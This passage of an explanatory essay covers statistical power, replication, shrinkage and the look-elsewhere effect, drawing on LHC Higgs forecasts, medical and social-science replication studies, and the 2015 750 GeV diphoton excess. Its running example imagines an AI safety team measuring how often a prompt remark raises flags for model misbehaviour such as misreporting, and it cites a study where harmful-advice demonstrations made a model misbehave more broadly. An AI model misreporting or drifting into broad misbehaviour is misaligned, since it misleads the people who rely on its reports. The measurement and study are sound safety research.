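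The upgraded accelerator, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030 and run until the early 2040s. The target for each experiment is 3,000 inverse femtobarns of usable data, about 21 times its Run 2 total. The collisions will also have slightly more energy, which raises the signal and most backgrounds by about 18%. Together these make *k* about 25, so 1.3 sigma becomes 6.5 under the square-root rule.

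The official forecast, in *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2025), is higher, at a combined 6.0 sigma with 2,000 inverse femtobarns per experiment and 7.2 sigma with 3,000. A slightly more optimistic version, which assumes 5% better identification of bottom quarks and tau particles, gives 7.6 sigma.

Going from 2,000 to 3,000 raises the combined figure by 20%, close to the 22% that the square-root rule predicts. The forecast for ATLAS alone rises by only about 16%, from 3.7 to 4.3, as one would expect if systematic uncertainties had started to matter.

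The combined forecast of 7.2 sigma also assumes that, for most types of decay, each experiment will match whichever of the two now has the better analysis. This assumption adds more than a sigma. The forecast is 4.3 sigma for ATLAS alone and 4.2 for CMS alone, and two independent searches of that strength combine to √(4.3² + 4.2²), or about 6.0. The collaborations have some grounds for the assumption. In one important channel, the trigger, the system that selects which collisions to record, limited CMS in Run 2, and CMS has since installed a better one.

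The signal is also somewhat uncertain. Zhang quotes an uncertainty of +6% and −23% on the predicted rate of the main production process. If the true rate is 23% lower and the significance falls roughly in proportion, 7.2 sigma becomes about 5.5.

### Guessing how the uncertainties will shrink

Nobody can know how well physicists will understand their detectors in 2041, so they calculate the forecast under several assumptions. The clearest account is *Projected sensitivity of searches for Higgs boson pair production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025), which covers some of the rarer decays, which produce several electrons, muons or tau particles, with or without a pair of photons. The expected significances for 3,000 inverse femtobarns of data are small because these decay channels are among the weakest.

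| Scenario | What it assumes | Without photons | With photons | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 uncertainties | Nothing improves | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Theory halved | Theoretical uncertainties fall by half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Baseline | Theory halved, and some experimental uncertainties shrink | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| No systematic uncertainties | Only random variation remains | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

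(This "baseline" is the name of a scenario and has nothing to do with the baseline rate in the example.)

In the baseline scenario, ATLAS adjusts each uncertainty according to its source. Some uncertainties exist because a calibration sample was too small. ATLAS scales one of these, in the estimate of particles mistaken for taus, by the square root of the luminosity, and sets several others to zero. It also drops the uncertainty from having simulated too few collisions, in effect assuming that future computers will be able to simulate enough. The uncertainty in recognising bottom quarks falls by half, and the uncertainty in photon efficiency by a fifth. The uncertainties in the energy of jets and in the identification of electrons keep their Run 2 values, because they come from limits of the detector that more collisions won't remove.

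The assumption that theoretical uncertainties will halve is of a different kind. It depends on theorists finishing better calculations over the next 15 years, rather than on the number of collisions recorded.

How much the systematic uncertainties matter depends on the channel. The channels with photons have few events and a background that physicists can measure on either side of the signal, so random variation dominates and the four scenarios give nearly the same forecast. In the channel with three electrons or muons, the forecast falls from 0.5 sigma without systematic uncertainties to 0.2 sigma with those of Run 2.

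The full ATLAS forecast combines all the decay channels. Kurdysh's *Non-resonant Higgs boson pair production and self-coupling determination with the ATLAS experiment* gives an expected significance of 4.3 sigma for the baseline scenario and 6.0 sigma without systematic uncertainties. By the square-root rule, (4.3/6.0)² is about a half, so the remaining systematic uncertainties reduce the significance about as much as losing half the data would.

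Adding channels doesn't average out an uncertainty that they share. Kita (2025) lists the ATLAS forecasts for individual channels as 3.54, 2.43, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.48 sigma. These would combine to 4.5 sigma if the channels were independent, but the actual combination gives 4.26, probably because of shared uncertainties. For example, an error in a theoretical calculation can push several channels in the same direction. A safety team that uses the same judge for all 20 scenarios has the same problem.

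### How 4 sigma became 7

In 2019, for the previous round of European long-range planning, ATLAS and CMS expected a combined significance of 4 sigma for Higgs pairs from 3,000 inverse femtobarns per experiment. In 2025 they expected 7.2 sigma from the same amount of data if each experiment matches the other's best analysis, and 6.0 sigma without that assumption. By the square-root rule, going from 4 to 7.2 sigma would otherwise take 3.2 times the data, and going from 4 to 6.0 would take 2.25 times.

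Tackmann, Blekman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Higgs Highlights of the HL-LHC projections by ATLAS and CMS* that the 2019 forecast used the methods of the 2016 data analysis. Since then both experiments have adopted deep learning, including networks that treat the particles in a jet as a graph, to recognise which jets came from bottom quarks or taus. Better recognition keeps more of the signal and lets in less background. The 2025 forecast also includes decay channels that the 2019 forecast left out.

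Part of the improvement comes from assumptions about the future, but ATLAS has already achieved some of it on data recorded years earlier. Kurdysh describes a new search for Higgs boson pairs in which one boson decays to two bottom quarks and the other to two photons. Before seeing the result, physicists calculate an expected upper limit, the largest signal strength that the data should still allow at 95% confidence if there are no pairs. A smaller expected limit means a more sensitive search. The earlier analysis of the Run 2 data had an expected limit of 5.0 times the Standard Model prediction. The new analysis identifies photons and bottom quarks better, which reduced the limit to 4.2 on the same data, about the same improvement as collecting 40% more collisions. Adding newer data reduces it to 2.6, close to the 2.4 that ATLAS had previously reached only by combining all its Run 2 channels.

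The observed limit on the Run 2 data instead rose from 4.0 to 4.8. A new selection picks up somewhat different events, with different statistical fluctuations, so the expected limit is a fairer way to compare two methods.

These forecasts leave the analysis unchanged. In the multilepton forecast, ATLAS didn't retrain its classifiers for the larger data set, though it could surely do better with 20 times the data. The two collaborations therefore call their scenarios conservative, and point out that past improvements have usually been larger than expected from the growth in data alone. The record since 2019 supports them, but it covers only one field, with thousands of people working on the problem.

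The safety team can also gain from better analysis. Suppose half of the 8 background flags are the judge's mistakes, and a better judge would remove them without missing any real cases. The background would fall to 4 flags while the signal stayed at 8. With the background known exactly, the expected significance for 400 runs would rise from 2.5 to 3.2 sigma, the same gain as from about 270 extra runs with the old judge. The ceiling would rise more. If the new background is still uncertain by 30%, *r* is now 2 and the ceiling goes from 2.6 to 4.5 sigma, which the team could not reach with the old judge however many runs it added.

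## From expected significance to the chance of a successful replication

A better judge would help the team detect an effect, but every forecast so far depends on an assumed effect size. The team's only estimate of that size comes from the 16 flags it wants to check. If some of those flags occurred by chance, the forecast is too optimistic.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Suppose the team plans another 400 runs and assumes the true rate is exactly the 4% it observed. The new significance should then vary around 2.49 sigma, the value from the counting formula, with a standard deviation of about 1. A replication usually counts as successful if the effect has the same direction as before and a two-sided p-value below 0.05, which means at least 1.96 sigma. This is stricter than the one-sided 5% threshold used earlier and requires 15 flags in the example instead of 14. The chance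 of success is Φ(2.49 − 1.96), or 70%.

This figure looks like new information about the finding, but it is only the p-value in another form. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show this for what they call observed power, the power of a test if the true effect equals the observed one:

observed power = Φ(observed significance − required significance)

The right-hand side depends on the experiment only through its significance. A result exactly on the threshold always has an observed power, also called post hoc power, of 50%. A two-sided p-value of 0.01 gives 73%, and 0.001 gives 91%. Observed power can't add evidence that the remark in the prompt matters, because anyone who knows the p-value can calculate it.

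Hoenig and Heisey were mainly criticizing researchers who got a non-significant result and then cited high observed power as evidence that there was no effect. Of two non-significant results, the one with the smaller p-value has the higher observed power, so by this reasoning it would be the better evidence for no effect, even though its data fit that hypothesis less well. They did not object to using power calculations to plan a future experiment. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) replies that the distinction between these uses is less clear than it looks, because a plan that relies on an observed effect has the same uncertainty. The safety team's plan relies on an observed effect.

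Replications planned this way can succeed far less often than expected. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. If the original effect sizes had been right, the typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of success. Only 49% of the papers replicated, counting each paper once even if it had several claims, and the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies but 0.10 in the replications. Some replications may have failed because circumstances had changed since the original study, but the original estimates were clearly too large on average.

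### Conditional and predictive power

The 70% is an example of conditional power, the chance of a significant replication if the true effect equals an assumed value. Micheloud and Held (2021), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, write it in terms of two numbers. One is the original test statistic, t, which is 2.49 in the example. The other is the relative sample size, c, the number of new runs divided by the number of old ones:

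conditional power = Φ(√c × t − 1.96)

The √c is the square-root rule again. With 510 fresh runs, *c* is 1.27 and the conditional power is 80%, a common target.

Predictive power allows for the uncertainty in the original estimate. In units of its own standard error, the team's estimate is 2.49 ± 1, so the true value could easily be 1.5 or 3.5. Micheloud and Held treat it as normally distributed around *t* with a standard deviation of 1. The replication's expected significance is √c times the true value, so it has a variance of *c*. Random variation in the new runs adds a variance of 1. The total standard deviation is √(c + 1), and so

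predictive power = Φ((√c × t − 1.96) / √(c + 1))

In the example, a same-size replication has a predictive power of about 65%, and the team needs about 740 fresh runs to reach 80%. Because predictive power includes the uncertainty in the original estimate, it is always closer to 50% than conditional power is, except when both are exactly 50%. In the example, that happens at about 250 runs.

These figures are slightly optimistic. With the exact 2.40 sigma instead of 2.49, the two powers for 400 runs are 67% and 62%. A direct Poisson calculation gives a 63% chance of 15 or more flags if the true rate is 4%.

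Conditional power approaches 100% as the replication grows, because enough runs would detect any real increase in the rate, however small. But predictive power can't exceed the probability that the effect really has the observed direction, because no number of runs can confirm an increase that doesn't exist. Under Micheloud and Held's assumptions, that probability is one minus half the two-sided p-value, or 99.4% in the example. They describe this limit as a mild penalty, and it is still 97.5% for an original result with p = 0.05.

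A limit that high should make the team suspicious, because it implies that a result at p = 0.05 has the right direction 39 times out of 40, however implausible the idea was. The limit comes from centring a normal distribution on the observed effect, which is what Bayes' theorem gives if every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, including enormous ones. Micheloud and Held acknowledge that this may be too optimistic, because published effects tend to be exaggerated.

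### The winner's curse

Suppose the remark raises the rate only from 2% to 3%. A batch of 400 runs then contains 12 flags on average, and only 23% of batches reach the 15 flags that count as significant. Those significant batches contain 16.8 flags on average, so a team that follows up only on them would estimate an average excess of 8.8 flags when the true excess is 4. Averaged over all batches, the estimate would be unbiased. The bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse, comes entirely from ignoring the batches with fewer flags.

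The winner's curse is weaker when the effect is easier to detect. If the true rate is 4%, 63% of batches are significant, and they overstate the excess by only 29%. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that, for normally distributed estimates, the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. A stricter threshold, such as 5 sigma, protects against false discoveries but increases the exaggeration in the estimates that pass. Van Zwet and Cator warn particularly against using a significant pilot study to choose the size of a large trial, which is roughly what the safety team is about to do. If the team also tried several other remarks and kept the most striking one, the exaggeration is probably even greater.

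The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving the estimate towards zero before using it. How far depends on how large true effects usually are. Suppose that true effects in a field follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and that the study's standard error is *s*. The best estimate is then

shrunken estimate = observed estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

If typical effects are about as large as the standard error, the estimate should be halved. The team's 8 extra flags become 4, and its 4% becomes 3%. Van Zwet and Cator show that after this correction, selecting large results no longer biases the estimate upwards, as long as the assumed distribution of effects is right.

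Many replication projects use a cruder rule. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* mentions projects that cut the original effect by 25% or 50% before calculating the sample size. For 80% power, these cuts raise the example's 510 runs to about 900 and 2,030, respectively. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, the researchers aimed for 90% power to detect two thirds of the original effect, and their samples were 3.5 times as large as the originals on average. Under their rule, the safety team would need about 1,530 runs.

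### What clinical trials suggest

With enough earlier studies, researchers can estimate the right amount of shrinkage instead of choosing it. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, did this with 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical evidence. They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value, which is the sum of the signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) and random noise with a variance of 1. They then fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the z-values and subtracted 1 from each component's variance to remove the noise. This gave them an estimate of the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios, even though the true effect in any single trial is unknown.

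The median trial had only 13% power to detect its true effect. Researchers usually design trials to have 80% or 90% power to detect the effect they hope to find, but most treatments work less well than that. A result that is just significant at p = 0.05 typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) extended the analysis to 45,955 z-values and applied it to replication. If a trial has p = 0.05, a replication of the same size has a 29% chance of success. The chance would be 50% if all effect sizes were equally plausible. For an 80% chance, the replication has to be 16.3 times as large as the original, compared with 10.2 times at p = 0.03 and 5.0 times at p = 0.01. The example's two-sided p-value is about 0.013, so the team would need about six times its original sample for an 80% chance.

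The table applies all three methods to the example. The last column uses the distribution that van Zwet and colleagues published.

| Fresh runs | Conditional power | Predictive power, all effect sizes equally plausible | Predictive power, effects distributed as in clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 400 | 70% | 65% | 42% |
| 510 | 80% | 71% | 48% |
| 740 | 92% | 80% | 58% |
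| 2,400 | over 99% | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 99% | 97% |

If effects in AI safety resemble those in medicine, a team that does 510 runs to get an 80% chance of a successful replication has only about an even chance. Van Zwet and Goodman dispute that treating all effect sizes as equally plausible is cautious, because doing so amounts to assuming that the signal-to-noise ratio is probably very large. Such large ratios are rare in the trials they studied.

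Nobody knows whether an AI evaluation resembles a clinical trial in this respect. Van Zwet and colleagues concede that some statisticians will refuse to treat even a new trial as a random draw from a database of old ones, because researchers usually know something specific about the new trial. They offer the average as a reference point that researchers can adjust when they have good reason for optimism or pessimism.

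### Replication chances estimated from whole fields

Nobody had checked this kind of forecast against actual replications until Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, did so for experimental economics, psychology and social science. Their model has three steps. Each study has a true effect *z*, measured in standard errors and drawn from a distribution π for its field. The study's estimate equals *z* plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Journals then publish the study with a probability that depends on the estimate. If z_p is the observed significance that corresponds to a p-value of *p*, the chance that a same-size replication succeeds is

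r(p) = ∫ Φ(z − 1.96) φ(z_p − z) π(z) dz / ∫ φ(z_p − z) π(z) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The formula averages the replication's power over all possible true effects. An effect counts for more if it is common in the field and would often produce the observed result. Like post hoc power, r(p) depends on the study only through its p-value. The only new information is π, which comes from other studies.

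To estimate π, Vu and Faridani used only the original studies from three replication projects: 18 in economics, 73 in psychology, and 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They assumed that true effects and standard errors are independent and that each follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves. They then compared their forecasts with the outcomes of 70 replications that academics had also bet on in prediction markets. For this test, they accounted for the size of the actual replications, most of which were larger than the originals.

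The forecasts were well calibrated, so findings with a forecast of 40%, for example, replicated about 40% of the time. The prediction markets were too optimistic. Vu and Faridani also calculated Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. Their model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The model did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217), and the two tied in psychology at 0.243.

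A formula using only p-values matched experts who could read the papers, which is impressive. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, so neither method was very good at telling which findings would replicate. The difference of 0.004 over 70 studies is also too small to show that the model is better than the markets. The calibration is more useful to a team that has to set a budget, because it suggests that the average chances are about right.

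The next table gives the chance that a same-size replication succeeds. The figures for medicine come from van Zwet and Goodman, and those for the other three fields come from Vu and Faridani.

| Original two-sided p-value | Post hoc power | Medicine | Economics experiments | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 38% | 23% | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
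| 0.01 | 73% | 44% | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 50% | 46% | 44% | 33% |

In Vu and Faridani's three fields, the chance of a successful replication is between 10% and 25% at p = 0.05 and between 23% and 40% at p = 0.01. The example has a p-value of 0.013, so its range would be slightly lower than the one at 0.01. The lowest figures are for social science, the one field in which the markets predicted better than the model, so they deserve somewhat less trust. In economics experiments, an 80% chance of replication requires an original p-value below 0.00006, about 4 sigma, which only 3 of the 18 studies reached. Vu and Faridani don't recommend this as a new threshold, because a stricter rule could discard useful evidence and encourage people to search harder for a significant result.

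They also developed a method that assumes no particular shape for π but needs many more results. They applied it to 21,740 test statistics from 684 economics articles. At p = 0.05, the estimated chance of replication was 34% for randomised trials and 43 to 50% for three kinds of observational study. The observational studies have much larger samples, and across all seven sets of studies the estimated chance rose steadily with the logarithm of the median sample size.

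### Why publication bias leaves the curve unchanged

Vu and Faridani prove that publication bias, the preference of journals for significant results, has no effect on r(p), though many people blame it for failed replications. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) summarises the best-known case of such failures, in which 97% of 100 psychology studies had reported significant effects but only 36% of the replications did.

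Suppose that a journal accepts every study with p = 0.01 and one in ten of those with p = 0.20. The studies with p = 0.01 are the same ones that an unbiased journal would have published, with the same mix of large and small true effects, so they replicate equally often. Publication bias therefore changes how many findings are published at each p-value, but not how often the findings at a given p-value replicate. The low figures in the table come from low power, because many of the true effects are small compared with the noise.

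The curve's prediction holds only if publication depends on the p-value alone. If a safety team also drops findings when the transcripts look unconvincing, the findings it keeps may replicate more often than the curve predicts. Researchers also have to report the p-value honestly. Reporting 0.06 as 0.049 makes little difference because the curve is nearly flat between those values, but trying ten judges and reporting only the smallest p-value could make a large difference.

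Publication bias also affects estimates of π. Published p-values are an unrepresentative sample, so a researcher who ignores the bias will get the wrong distribution and the wrong curve. Vu and Faridani correct for it by estimating how likely studies are to be published at different levels of significance.

### A failed replication is weak evidence of no effect

If most replications of real but small effects fail, a failed replication is only weak evidence against an effect. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if a same-size replication would detect it less than 5% of the time. In economics experiments, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near null. A successful replication lowers that chance to 2%, because near-null effects almost never replicate. A failed one raises it only to 21%, because most findings with p = 0.05 fail to replicate anyway. In social science, the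 chance starts at 76% and falls to 21% after a success or rises to 82% after a failure.

In the example too, a replication with 400 fresh runs fails 98% of the time if the remark does nothing and 77% of the time if the true rate is 3%. A failure is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with no effect as with a 3% rate. With 1,600 fresh runs, it would be more than 3 times as likely. For this reason, Vu and Faridani recommend making the replication as large as feasible, taking into account the cost of the data and the consequences of a wrong decision.

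The asymmetry matters more in AI safety than in most fields. A team whose replication fails will be tempted to close the investigation, but if the replication was small, the team has learned almost nothing about a possibly dangerous behaviour. It would do better to report the range of rates consistent with the new runs.

*The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size* (Held, Micheloud and Pawel, 2020) points out that a very large replication, by contrast, can be significant even if the new effect is tiny. With 6,400 fresh runs, the safety team could get a significant result from a rate of 2.4%, even though the excess would be only one fifth as large as the original. The team should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect would matter.

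### What an AI safety team would need

To build its own curve, a team needs a record of the comparisons it has made, including the uninteresting ones. Suppose it has tested 50 other remarks or conditions in a similar way and converted each result to a z-value. If none of them had an effect, the z-values would have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is instead 1.5, the variance is 2.25, of which 1 is noise and 1.25 comes from true differences. The team should then multiply a new estimated difference by 1.25/2.25, or 0.56. This shrinks the 4% rate to about 3.1% and lowers the chance that a same-size replication succeeds to 32%.

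That chance depends heavily on the standard deviation. It would be 8% if the standard deviation were 1.1 and 57% if it were 3. Fifty comparisons are enough to measure the standard deviation to within about 10%, which in this case narrows the chance to between 24% and 38%. The calculation assumes that true effects are roughly normally distributed and that the noise has a variance of 1. The second assumption would be false if runs of the same scenario tend to give the same answer.

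Companies that run thousands of online experiments already make this kind of correction. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a method from Meta that estimates the distribution of effects from the company's own tests and adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that shrinkage partly corrects the winner's curse when it is fitted to a testing programme's actual effects rather than chosen by the analyst.

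Nobody seems to have published a distribution of true effects for AI research. The nearest thing is probably *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests. It found that most tests have a predictable level of noise that depends mainly on the models' accuracy. That helps a team calculate a standard error, but it doesn't show how often a suspected effect turns out to be real.

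The published literature would be a poor substitute for a team's own records. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations from fluid dynamics. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. A statistical correction for missing null results can't fix a weak comparison. The same paper reports that the share of positive findings in psychology falls from 96% to 44% when journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result.

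Testing a curve also requires replications, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes independent replications as uncommon in AI. Some papers include good replications of their own results. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that examples of harmful advice make a model misbehave more broadly when the prompt presents them as demonstrations than when it presents them as documents. The first experiments reused one set of eight examples, so the researchers repeated the test with ten new sets for each of two subjects. The difference was 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports, and both 95% intervals excluded differences below about 20 points. All the methods in this section would have predicted success for an effect of that size. Their forecasts differ most for small effects like the one in the invented example.

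AI agents may soon make replications cheap enough to supply the missing data, but at present their failures are better evidence about the agents than about the papers. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents each reproduced between 10 and 27 of 100 claims from machine learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the claims in the "run" tier but only 12% in the "reimplement" tier. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recreate figures from published papers in one hour on part of a single GPU, often by scaling down the experiment. A failure under those conditions is very weak evidence against the original result.

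The medical method is also harder to apply to AI tests because their sizes can vary much more. Van Zwet and Goodman argue that signal-to-noise ratios are comparable across trials because cost and ethics keep trials from being much larger than necessary. But a safety team can run one test 400 times and another 40,000 times, and the second will have ten times the signal-to-noise ratio for the same effect. The team should compare its finding with tests of similar size, or estimate the distribution of effects instead of signal-to-noise ratios.

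### Pooling the old and new runs

Once the team has its new runs, it might prefer to analyse all 800 together, since discarding 400 runs that cost money seems wasteful.

If the team pools the data and keeps the usual threshold, however, it will often confirm an effect that doesn't exist. The background should produce 16 flags in 800 runs, and the team needs 25 for a significant result. The first 400 runs already produced 16, so the 400 new runs need to produce only 9. The background alone should produce 8 of those, so even if the remark does nothing, the team has a 41% chance of reaching 25. If the team tests the new runs by themselves, it needs 15 flags, and the chance of a false confirmation is 1.7%. Adding runs until the total becomes significant would make a false confirmation from the pooled test even more likely.

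The success rate can depend heavily on whether the analysis includes the original data. In the replications in the social and behavioural sciences, 74.8% of papers counted as successes when the researchers combined the original and new data, compared with 49.3% when they used the new data alone. All the original results were positive, so including them made success more likely.

Micheloud and Held describe a fairer version, in which the pooled analysis must meet the same standard as two independent studies that are each significant in the same direction. This is stricter than requiring a single p-value of 0.05, so they use a two-sided level of α²/2, which is 0.00125 when α is 0.05. In the example, the team would need 31 flags in 800 runs. It already has 16, so it needs 15 more, the same number as when it tests the new runs alone. The two methods differ more when the first result is very strong.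 A first batch with 20 flags would meet the stricter level by itself, and the team might decide that it needs no replication. Micheloud and Held consider this a clear disadvantage of pooling, because a flaw in the first experiment would then go unchecked.

Held (2019), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, makes the more basic objection that pooling takes the original result at face value, when the purpose of a replication is to test whether that result should be believed. He proposes a "sceptical p-value" that treats the two studies differently. To calculate it, he finds the prior belief in small effects that is just strong enough to make the original result unconvincing, then measures how badly the replication conflicts with that prior. The standard is demanding enough that if the team's second batch also had 16 flags in 400 runs, the two-sided sceptical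 p-value would be 0.08, above the usual 0.05. Held and colleagues later relaxed the threshold, and the same pair of results would pass under the newer rule.

Pooling is still reasonable for estimating the size of the effect if the team has a good record of its past effects and shrinks the estimate. For example, if the new batch has 12 flags, the pooled rate is 3.5%, which is probably too high because the team would not have started the replication without a striking first batch. The new runs alone give 3%, which avoids that bias but is less precise. Without a good record of past effects, the new runs are the safer guide to both whether the effect is real and how large it is.

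## Searching many places and looking more than once

A fresh batch also protects the team from a problem that the first p-value doesn't reflect, which is how many other things it tested. Suppose the team had measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each with its own 400 runs and a 2% baseline, and followed up misreporting because it had the most flags. If the remark changes nothing, the chance of 16 or more flags for misreporting is still 0.0082. The chance that at least one of the 20 behaviours gets that many is much higher:

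1 − (1 − 0.0082)²⁰ = 0.15

Physicists call 0.0082 the local p-value because it applies to one place chosen in advance, and 0.15 the global p-value because it applies to the whole search. The local significance is 2.4 sigma, but the global significance is only 1.0 sigma. The team would need 18 flags instead of 14 to get a global p-value below 0.05.

The calculation assumes that the 20 behaviours are independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because the same judge scores them all, the team has in effect searched fewer than 20 places, and the global p-value lies between 0.0082 and 0.15.

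### Counting places that overlap

The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, about 18 in this case. Physicists who look for a bump in a range of masses can't find this factor by counting the places they searched, because neighbouring masses share many of the same events. They can instead simulate thousands of experiments without a signal, find the largest excess in each, and count how often it is at least as significant as the one in the real data. For a very significant excess, this takes far too many simulations.

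Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, proposed a shortcut. As the assumed mass moves across the range, the discovery statistic q₀ goes up and down. In about 100 simulated experiments, physicists count how often it rises through a low level c₀, which happens several times in almost every one. Theory then predicts how rarely it would rise through the much higher level *c* seen in the real data:

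global p ≈ local p + N(c₀) e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

Here N(c₀) is the average number of crossings per experiment. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma, and Grosso and colleagues give the global significance as 5.1 sigma for masses from 110 to 600 GeV, a trial factor of roughly 100. With c₀ = 0.5, the formula gives this trial factor if N(c₀) is about five. The trial factor also grows in proportion to the local significance, because a higher peak stays above its threshold over a narrower mass range, so more separate peaks could fit into the range searched.

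Deciding which tests count as part of the search is harder. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) disputes a claimed particle at 151 GeV and argues for counting every test the physicists ran, as well as every test they would have run if the data had been different. The original claim used a trial factor of 5. The comment calculates a factor of about 12 for the mass range, but can't calculate one for the choices of data and tests that the results may have influenced. A safety team has the same difficulty if it tried three judges or dropped a prompt because it wasn't working.

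Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, simulated a search of 28 independent mass distributions for a bump of any width. A bump with a local significance of 5 sigma had a global significance of only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma, which fell to about 1.5 sigma with 280 distributions. Real distributions are correlated, so these global figures are probably too low. Chekanov and Weik would keep the usual 5 sigma threshold when a theory has predicted the place and the kind of signal. A safety team can get the same benefit by writing down which behaviour it expects before it runs any experiments.

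### The bump at 750 GeV

In mid-December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. No known particle has that mass. According to *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), the ATLAS excess had a local significance of 3.9 sigma in 3.2 inverse femtobarns of data. The search covered masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths of up to 10% of the mass, so the global significance was only 2.1 sigma. The background alone had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of producing an excess that large at that mass and width, but about a 1 in 56 chance of producing one anywhere in the search.

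CMS first reported a local significance of 2.6 sigma and a global significance of at most 1.2 sigma, as Kanemura, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2015) recount in *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model*. It later added collisions recorded with its magnet off and combined the result with its 2012 data. *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016) reports a local significance of 3.4 sigma and a global significance of 1.6 sigma, and the collaboration concludes that it needs more data.

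The ATLAS and CMS results matched only loosely, although their agreement looked like a replication. The ATLAS data fit a wide bump better and the CMS data a narrow one, and a CMS peak at 730 or 780 GeV would probably have impressed people nearly as much. If ATLAS had fixed the place to look, the first CMS result would have needed little correction for searching, and the chance of a 2.6 sigma fluctuation there would have been only about 1 in 200.

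The excess impressed theorists. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) estimated its combined global significance at more than 3 sigma and called it "strong evidence for new physics". By the time Strumia (2016) wrote *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess*, he could cite more than 300 papers. He considered an instrumental or theoretical error impossible, so he called the excess "either the biggest statistical fluctuation since decades, or the main discovery".

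Strumia put the combined local significance at about 4 sigma and offered three trial factors. The factor is about 100 if one counts only the places a bump could have appeared in the same data, about 1,000 if one includes similar data sets, and about 10,000 if one also includes the ten or so times physicists had repeated such searches over the decades. These factors reduce 4 sigma to 2.7, 1.9 and 0.6 respectively. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) describes a truly global significance as hard or impossible to estimate. Strumia didn't try to settle the matter because new data would soon do so.

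### The dispute over the background curve

Some physicists doubted even the local 3.9 sigma. ATLAS estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the whole range of masses, but had few events above 750 GeV. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) objected in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* that the many events at low masses determined almost the whole curve. Adding one free parameter to the ATLAS function lowered the local significance to 2.9 sigma, and using a two-component function, which let the curve bend separately at high masses, lowered it to 2.0 sigma. They argued that the data justified the extra parameters.

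Kavanagh (2016), in *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS*, repeated the fit and found 3.6 to 3.8 sigma for all the functions that described the background adequately, when the bump's width was left free. He attributed the disagreement to empty bins at high masses, which Davis and colleagues had left out. Any smooth background curve has to stay low in those bins, which also limits how high it can be at 750 GeV. When Kavanagh included them, even the two-component function gave 3.8 sigma.

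Kavanagh had to read the counts off a published graph, which could shift his results by about 0.2 sigma, far too little to explain the difference. ATLAS had also checked its curve against a separate estimate based largely on simulation. Between 720 and 780 GeV, the curve predicted 6.8 background events and the separate estimate predicted 6.7. The 2016 result also favours Kavanagh. ATLAS used the same type of curve again that year, and a badly shaped curve would probably have left an excess in the new data too.

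### The forecast for 2016 and the result

By August 2016 each experiment had recorded almost four times as much new data as in 2015. If the signal had been real and as large as it looked, then by the square-root rule the new ATLAS data alone should have shown it at 3.9 × √(12.2/3.2) = 7.6 sigma.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Data from 2015 (inverse femtobarns) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Local significance in 2015 data | 3.9 | 2.9 |
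| New data by August 2016 (inverse femtobarns) | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Forecast for the new data alone | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Forecast for both years together | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Observed near 750 GeV, both years together | 2.3 | 0.8 |

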